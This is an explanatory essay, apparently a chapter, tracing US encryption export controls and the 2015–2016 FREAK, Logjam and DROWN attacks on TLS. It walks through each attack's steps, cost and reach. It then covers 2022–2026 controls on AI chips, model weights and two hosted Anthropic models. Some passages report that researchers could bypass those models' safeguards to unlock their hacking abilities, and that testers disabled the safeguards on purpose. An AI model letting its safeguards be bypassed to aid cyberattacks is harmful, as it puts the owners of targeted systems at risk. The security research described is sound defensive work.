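The National Research Council's committee concluded that the advantages of more widespread cryptography outweighed the disadvantages, and it recommended looser export controls. Many critics of the controls had expected the committee to support the administration. Diffie and Landau report that thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances and that many had worked for the government, including the chair, Kenneth Dam, who had been a senior State Department official under Reagan.

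The government showed little interest in restoring the old limits after it lifted them. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea after several weeks. Diffie and Landau suggest that agencies learned more about terrorists from traffic analysis, the study of who contacts whom, than from listening to conversations. Encrypting a message does not usually hide who sent or received it.

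### Export options in modern software

The controls also did harm that nobody measured until 2015. A secure web connection begins with a handshake, a short exchange of messages in which the browser lists the combinations of key exchange method and cipher it supports and the website's server picks one. Later versions of SSL, Netscape's system, are called TLS. To comply with the American rules, SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included export combinations with 512-bit public keys and 40-bit ciphers.

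Under the next version, TLS 1.1, programmers were supposed to stop using these options, and the main browsers no longer requested them. But the code remained in libraries, the ready-made packages that programmers build into browsers and servers, and many servers still accepted the old options. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Attack of the week* (2015) that experts had not worried because they thought almost no servers still offered export encryption, and that a browser and server would choose something stronger anyway. Even if the browser and server chose export encryption, breaking a new 512-bit key for every connection seemed too much work.

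### FREAK

Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues tested eight TLS libraries by sending them handshake messages in the wrong order (*A Messy State of the Union*, 2017). A sound library should refuse such a message and close the connection. Six had serious flaws, one of which made the FREAK attack possible. The attacker needed control of a point on the network between the browser and the server, such as a wireless router.

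1. The browser asks for an ordinary connection using RSA, the public-key cipher. The attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA.
2. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit public key, signed to prove that it comes from the real server. The attacker disguises the reply as part of an ordinary connection.
3. An ordinary RSA handshake has no such temporary key, so the browser should refuse it. A vulnerable browser accepts it and uses it instead of the server's full-length key.
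4. The browser encrypts the secret for the session with the weak key. An attacker who has factored that key can read the secret, and then read or change everything the browser and server send.

Factoring a 512-bit key took hours, longer than a browser would wait. But many servers created one temporary key when they started and reused it until they restarted, so an attacker could break the key in advance. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers spent about $100 to break the export key of the NSA's own website. They could then insert content into the site's pages, but this gave them no access to the agency's internal network.

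When the flaw was publicly announced on 3 March 2015 (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015), most mobile browsers and a majority of desktop browsers were vulnerable, and more than a quarter of secure web servers still accepted export-grade RSA. Programmers fixed the browsers by making them refuse the unexpected key, and server operators could protect their visitors by switching off the export options. OpenSSL had already released its fix in January, according to the security publisher Feisty Duck. OpenSSL's developers later rewrote the code that checks the order of messages.

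### Logjam

Logjam, which researchers also revealed in 2015, attacked the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a key. The two sides first agree openly on a prime number, which was 23 in the example with Alice and Bob. The export rules limited this prime to 512 bits.

Logjam began like FREAK, with the attacker changing the browser's request to the export version. The server then signed and sent a 512-bit prime. The signature did not cover the choice between export and ordinary encryption, so the attacker could pass the weak prime off as an ordinary one (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, 2019). FREAK needed a programming mistake in the browser, but Logjam exploited a flaw in the design of TLS, so even a browser that followed the standard correctly could be vulnerable.

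The attacker still had to work out one side's secret number before the browser timed out. Most of that calculation depends only on the prime, and two primes accounted for 92% of the popular websites that accepted the export version. One of them came with many copies of Apache, the free web server program. The researchers spent about a week preparing for each prime, using thousands of processor cores for part of the work. They could then break a typical connection in about 70 seconds. Some browsers normally timed out sooner, but the researchers kept Firefox connections open indefinitely by sending warning messages that reset the browser's timer.

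The makers of the main browsers responded by blocking short primes, and Google removed this form of Diffie-Hellman from Chrome. Adrian and colleagues also advised server operators to disable the export options and use primes of at least 2,048 bits.

### DROWN

In 2016 another group found a way to use SSLv2, an obsolete early version of Netscape's design, to attack connections that never used it. SSLv2 had a replacement by 1996 but was not formally retired until 2011, according to CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers*. Administrators saw little danger in leaving it switched on because modern browsers would not use it.

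Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), in *DROWN*, adapted an attack from 1998. When a browser encrypts a session secret with RSA, it first puts the secret into a standard format. RSA lets an attacker alter the encrypted secret without reading it. If the attacker can learn which altered versions still have the right format, they can gradually work out the original. Servers therefore hide this information by continuing with a random key when the format is wrong. SSLv2's export ciphers made that defence useless:

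1. The attacker records about 1,000 ordinary TLS connections.
2. The attacker alters one of the encrypted secrets and sends it to a server that uses the same RSA key and still accepts SSLv2, asking for a 40-bit cipher.
3. The server replies with a message encrypted under a key that depends on what it found. Only 40 bits of the key are secret, so the attacker finds them by brute force.
4. The attacker sends the same altered secret again. If the same 40 bits also decrypt the second reply, the format was right. If they do not, the server was using random keys.
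5. After about 40,000 such connections, the attacker has enough information to decrypt one of the 1,000 recorded sessions.

One session in a thousand may be enough, since it might contain a password. The calculation took under eight hours on rented Amazon computers and cost $440. It covered about 780 times as many keys as a full 40-bit search, which works out to less than 60 cents per full search. A full search on the graphics computer that an MIT student used in 1996 would have cost more than $1,100 by its maker's method of accounting, though that search was for a different cipher.

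A server could be vulnerable even if it did not accept SSLv2 itself. Many organisations used the same RSA key for their website and email, so an attacker could use an old mail server to decrypt connections to an up-to-date website. About 17% of secure web servers accepted SSLv2, but shared keys brought the vulnerable total to 33%, or 11.5 million.

Server operators had to switch off SSLv2 on every machine that shared the key. Updating the browser did not help, because the browser took no part in the SSLv2 connections. OpenSSL's developers changed their software to prevent vulnerable server configurations, and Microsoft had already disabled SSLv2 in the supported versions of its web server.

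### How many servers were vulnerable

The FREAK figures below come from scans run the day after the announcement, as reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *24 hours after FREAK 766 cloud providers still vulnerable*. A browser-trusted server is one whose identity certificate browsers accept.

| Attack | All secure web servers | Browser-trusted servers | Top million websites | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
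| FREAK | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.7% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Logjam | Not given | 3.4% | 8.4% | Adrian and colleagues |
| DROWN | 33% | 22% | 25% | Aviram and colleagues |

For Logjam and DROWN, the column for the top million counts only sites that offered secure connections. All the percentages refer to vulnerable servers, not actual attacks. FREAK also required a vulnerable browser, and both FREAK and Logjam required the attacker to interfere with the connection while it was in progress. Virus Bulletin thought FREAK would suit government spies better than ordinary criminals.

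### The rule and the old code

The FREAK, Logjam and DROWN attacks exploited cryptography that had been weakened to comply with the export rules. FREAK used 512-bit RSA keys, Logjam used 512-bit Diffie-Hellman primes, and DROWN used 40-bit ciphers. Aviram and colleagues concluded that deliberately weakened encryption was still harming security long after the rules behind it had ended.

The rules also made the software more complicated, which led to security flaws even when the keys were strong. SSLv2 sent most of an export key unencrypted and protected only 40 bits. From at least 1998 until early 2015, OpenSSL wrongly allowed unencrypted key bytes with strong ciphers too. This mistake allowed a second version of the DROWN attack that needed no 40-bit search and took under a minute on an ordinary computer. An estimated 26% of secure web servers were vulnerable to it.

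After January 2000, American companies no longer needed export-grade encryption to sell ordinary products abroad, but programmers and server operators kept the old options for another fifteen years, mainly so that new software could still communicate with old software. In Dark Reading's *SSL DROWNs in yet another serious security flaw*, Bruce Schneier said this wish for backward compatibility was the underlying problem. In 2010 OpenSSL's developers removed SSLv2's ciphers from the default list but left the code in place. A bug still let attackers select ciphers that the server had not offered, including export ciphers that its operator had disabled.

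Without the rule, programmers would have had little reason to create special 512-bit options, and if they had deleted those options soon after 2000, neither FREAK nor Logjam would have worked in 2015. The rule is less to blame for DROWN, because SSLv2 also had serious flaws unrelated to the rule, which researchers had found in the 1990s.

Some old encryption would have become dangerous even without export rules. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a government could prepare an attack on one widely used 1,024-bit prime, twice as long as the export limit allowed, and then eavesdrop on about 18% of popular secure websites. The prime those sites used had once been strong enough, whereas the export options were weak from the start, as their designers knew.

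## How the precedents have been applied to AI chips and models, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the American government has used export controls to limit foreign access to advanced AI. Most of these controls cover the chips that train and run AI models. Like many of the machines on CoCom's lists, the chips are physical goods from a few makers. In January 2025 the government issued a rule on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are a file, so anyone who has them can copy them, as people copied PGP. In June 2026 the government restricted two hosted models, which customers could use only over the internet and never received a copy of. Neither precedent dealt with anything quite like that kind of access.

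### The growing list of chip controls

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best chips, which are made in Taiwan. The first Trump administration had cut off particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei, from American technology. The Biden administration's controls covered China's whole chip industry, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, promised a "high fence" around only a "small yard" of militarily important technology.

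Lind and Mastanduno doubted that the range of controlled technologies would stay small. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, they draw three lessons from CoCom: control lists grow, banned goods get through, and allies quarrel. The table can be used to test the first lesson. It draws mainly on their account up to August 2025 and on the Commerce Department's rules for 2026.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
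| October 2022 | Licences for sending the most advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New performance thresholds; licences for 43 more countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on fast memory for AI chips and 24 more types of equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide chip licensing and a control on model weights | Tighter, but never enforced |
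| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter, reversed by August |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that rent to Chinese companies; five more countries | Tighter |

The list grew largely because companies kept finding ways around it. When the Biden administration barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China, Nvidia sold weaker versions there, called the A800 and H800, much as American software companies had made 40-bit programs for export. Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024. New thresholds in October 2023 covered the weaker versions too.

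But the list also shrank at times. The second Trump administration restricted the H20, another chip designed for the Chinese market, then allowed sales again within months, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that officials would deny licenses to sell the H200 to China. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that American buyers had enough supply and that a third party in the United States had tested the chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The pressure to loosen these controls came from Washington, whereas CoCom's list had shrunk mostly under pressure from Europe when governments wanted trade.

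### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese buyers have used front companies and transit countries, as Soviet buyers did. Lind and Mastanduno cite reports of dummy companies in India, Taiwan and Singapore, of $1 billion of Nvidia chips smuggled during the second Trump administration, and of more than a dozen state-affiliated organisations buying restricted chips. A small batch of chips fits in a shoebox and is much easier to hide than a 220-tonne milling machine.

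The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, which would be on the order of a million chips at one to two kilowatts each. Part of the evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it goes first, so a server shipped through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures.

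This shows that servers take indirect routes, but not that the trade is illegal, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the servers contain AI chips, because those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. They estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The prices are good evidence that the shipments included AI servers, but the total for all routes also relies on private data that outsiders cannot check.

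In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chip diversion and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

Chinese companies could also rent computing power legally. A 2023 rule required exporters to get a licence before selling advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, and the department reminded them of this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a locally owned data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers over the internet. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported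 suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had done this. Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China itself, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and those that already had them must get one within 90 days. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

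The limit is 12 million units of a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H200 chips. The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that operate as one, but a customer could presumably rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. Nanos and colleagues write that Chinese companies can also still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

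### Chinese progress and the case for the controls

Lind and Mastanduno think China is much better than the Soviet Union was at using the technology it obtains. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, could not buy the most advanced Dutch machines for printing circuits, so it used an older type to make chips that were only a few years behind the best. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that experts compared with leading American ones although DeepSeek had trained it on far fewer and weaker chips.

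Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed under the controls. They note that in late 2024 Chinese models with published weights had less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, and that in 2026 they had about 61% of the traffic among its top models. But customers also choose models for their low prices, so these figures measure popularity better than ability.

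In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it considerably weaker than the best closed models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Given 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference.

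Nobody can say how much of the gap the controls caused, because American companies might have led without them. CoCom's effect could not be measured for the same kind of reason. DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, because Chinese companies had stockpiled Nvidia's A800s and H800s while they could still buy them legally.

There is better evidence that the controls raised costs. One expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. SMIC also got far fewer usable chips from its advanced production than its Taiwanese rival TSMC did. The smuggling suggests that Chinese chips were not good enough or plentiful enough, since buyers would otherwise have had little reason to take the risk.

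Lind and Mastanduno suspect scarcity may even speed up Chinese innovation by forcing companies to write more efficient software and build their own equipment. The Chinese government also seems to see some benefit in scarcity. After Washington allowed limited H200 sales, Beijing discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying the chips so that they would buy Chinese ones instead, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The companies and the government can reasonably disagree about buying from Nvidia, because a company may want to train a model this year while the government wants a chip industry in ten years. The controls could therefore slow Chinese AI for some years and still strengthen China's chipmakers in the long run.

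### Allies and other suppliers

CoCom's members mostly feared the Soviet Union. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of their trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Lind and Mastanduno. China can also retaliate by withholding minerals that these countries' industries need.

No committee like CoCom coordinates the chip controls. American officials negotiate with one government at a time, as they did in early 1949. Chinese companies used the delays to stockpile equipment before other countries' rules took effect. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch government limited its sales only "under significant duress". Japan resisted American proposals to cover chemicals, and South Korea passed no controls of its own. The United States also gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC waivers for their factories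 in China. These avoided disputes but somewhat weakened the embargo, much as exceptions did in CoCom.

The United States has one advantage it lacked in the 1950s. Almost every advanced chip depends on American tools or design software, and the foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make with them. When Reagan claimed similar powers over the Siberian pipeline, European governments told their companies to defy him. None of Lind and Mastanduno's recent examples involves a government doing that, so their third lesson is so far mostly a warning about what could happen.

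The November 2026 rule may further frustrate allies. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials consider likely routes to China. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Department also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. In the 1980s, by contrast, Washington offered neutral countries easier licensing in return for their help.

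Large suppliers still reacted quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold, according to Nanos and colleagues. As Netscape and Microsoft showed in the 1990s, a few large companies with a lot to lose are easier to regulate than volunteers sharing software by modem.

### Model weights and the rule of January 2025

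Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable disk. A country that controls only chips therefore cannot stop someone from carrying a finished model abroad.

In its last days in office the Biden administration issued a rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, it also added a new control on the weights of certain advanced models. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers kept the weights private. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If 10,000 of them averaged 40% of that speed, reaching the threshold would take

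10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 25 million seconds,

or about 290 days. Only a few companies could afford that.

According to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, the 2025 rule did not cover weights that anyone could download. In 1996, by contrast, the Commerce Department had refused encryption the usual exemption for publicly available software. The 2025 exclusion spared officials from trying to control files that were already on computers around the world, and it avoided a dispute over free speech. Courts had protected source code because programmers read it to exchange ideas, but people do not read weights that way, so it is unclear how far those rulings would extend to weights.

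For closed models, licensing could have had some effect. A developer that wanted to store its model in a foreign data centre would have had to apply for a licence, and officials could have set security conditions. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security also told companies that rent out computing power to treat it as a warning sign if a customer from certain countries wanted help to train a model large enough to be controlled. But licensing would not have stopped theft, just as export controls had not protected the plans of the F-18's radar. A developer's own security matters more against theft than any licensing rule.

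The rule was never tested in practice. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the November 2026 rule removed it. As of December 2026 the Commerce Control List has no separate entry for model weights.

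### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Trump administration had presented itself as an opponent of controls on AI models, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 only set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government. Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The licence requirement included deemed exports, so it also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

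Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department had regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for applying that ground to every foreigner.

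Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary. According to Mayer Brown, press reports said an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the concern was a technique that amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said the examples it had seen were minor, already known, and within reach of other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge between the two accounts.

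Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Netscape had faced a similar problem with downloads of its browser. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

The government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order entirely, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported.

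According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. In the 1970s, by contrast, officials from five American departments reviewed each CoCom exception request.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

A customer who asks a hosted model a question sends text to a data centre and gets text back. An essay in the Harvard Law Review discussed whether the provider exports anything in this exchange, and the June order was based on the assumption that it does.

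The department had advised otherwise in 2009, 2011 and 2014, when it told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they received no technology or source code. That advice was still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill suggests that the department did not clearly have that power already.

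Calling the model itself "technology" was also a problem, because the 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one.

The government's position is easier to defend when applied to particular replies from a model. A model that explains a controlled manufacturing method to a foreigner, or writes working attack code, may be releasing technology much as an engineer does in a deemed export. Mayer Brown suggests that the department may have meant to address only such dangerous output. But the June order also stopped foreigners from using the models for harmless tasks such as drafting a letter, which this argument would not justify.

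The government withdrew the order before any court had settled the question. An American company with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but the withdrawal removed the restriction it was challenging. Changes to the rules had ended Philip Karn's case in much the same way.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips requires a licence to ship or transfer the chips if the data centre will use them for a forbidden purpose. This mostly avoids the problem of having to treat the rental as an export. It works because the data centre has to obtain the chips, but the department cannot use the same approach for a hosted model running in the United States. As of early December, the Remote Access Security Act was still pending.

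### How far the encryption controls are a guide

One could argue from PGP and SSLeay that AI models should not be controlled at all. Export controls on encryption software failed because one copy abroad was enough for it to spread, and foreign programmers could write their own. If AI models are also software, controls on them should fail for the same reasons.

The comparison with encryption leaves out computing power. PGP ran on ordinary PCs, and one programmer could write SSLeay from published documents. A lone programmer could not build a large AI model from a published description, because training takes too much computing power. Running one is also expensive. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need about 20 of them just to hold K3's weights at one byte each. A stolen model is therefore worth much less to someone without chips, so chip controls can reinforce controls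 on weights, whereas nothing reinforced the controls on encryption.

Restricting chips does less to keep China from using a stolen model than it does for most other countries. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A government that can find thousands of chips can easily find the 20 needed to run a model. A shortage would limit how many people could use the stolen model at once and how fast it could be improved, but it would not stop a Chinese agency from running it. DeepSeek also showed that developers can get more capability from less computing power, so a limit such as 10²⁶ operations may let through more capable models each year, just as CoCom's speed limits for computers went out of date between reviews.

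The encryption precedent fits published weights best. Nobody can take them back, and American law has little power over a Chinese developer that gives them away. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests, and anyone who has the weights can try to remove those safeguards.

Officials never managed to recall a copy of PGP, but a company can withdraw access to a model it hosts. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a single letter, and users kept only the replies they already had. The order's main weakness was therefore its breadth, not leakage. It cut off allies, American customers and Anthropic's own staff as well as any spies.

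The order may also have driven customers elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese company Z.ai released a new model the next day, advertising that anyone could download it and run it on their own hardware. They also note that a Japanese laboratory promised customers a model "without the risk of export controls". They treat these releases as responses to the order. The marketing probably was a response, but large models take long enough to build that development had probably begun before the order.

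Customers have left American suppliers over export controls before. Lind and Mastanduno blame such controls for a fall in American companies' share of the world satellite market from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. Satellite buyers could turn to European manufacturers, but the K3 results suggest that in July 2026 a foreign bank looking for flaws in its own software still had no alternative as good as the best American models.
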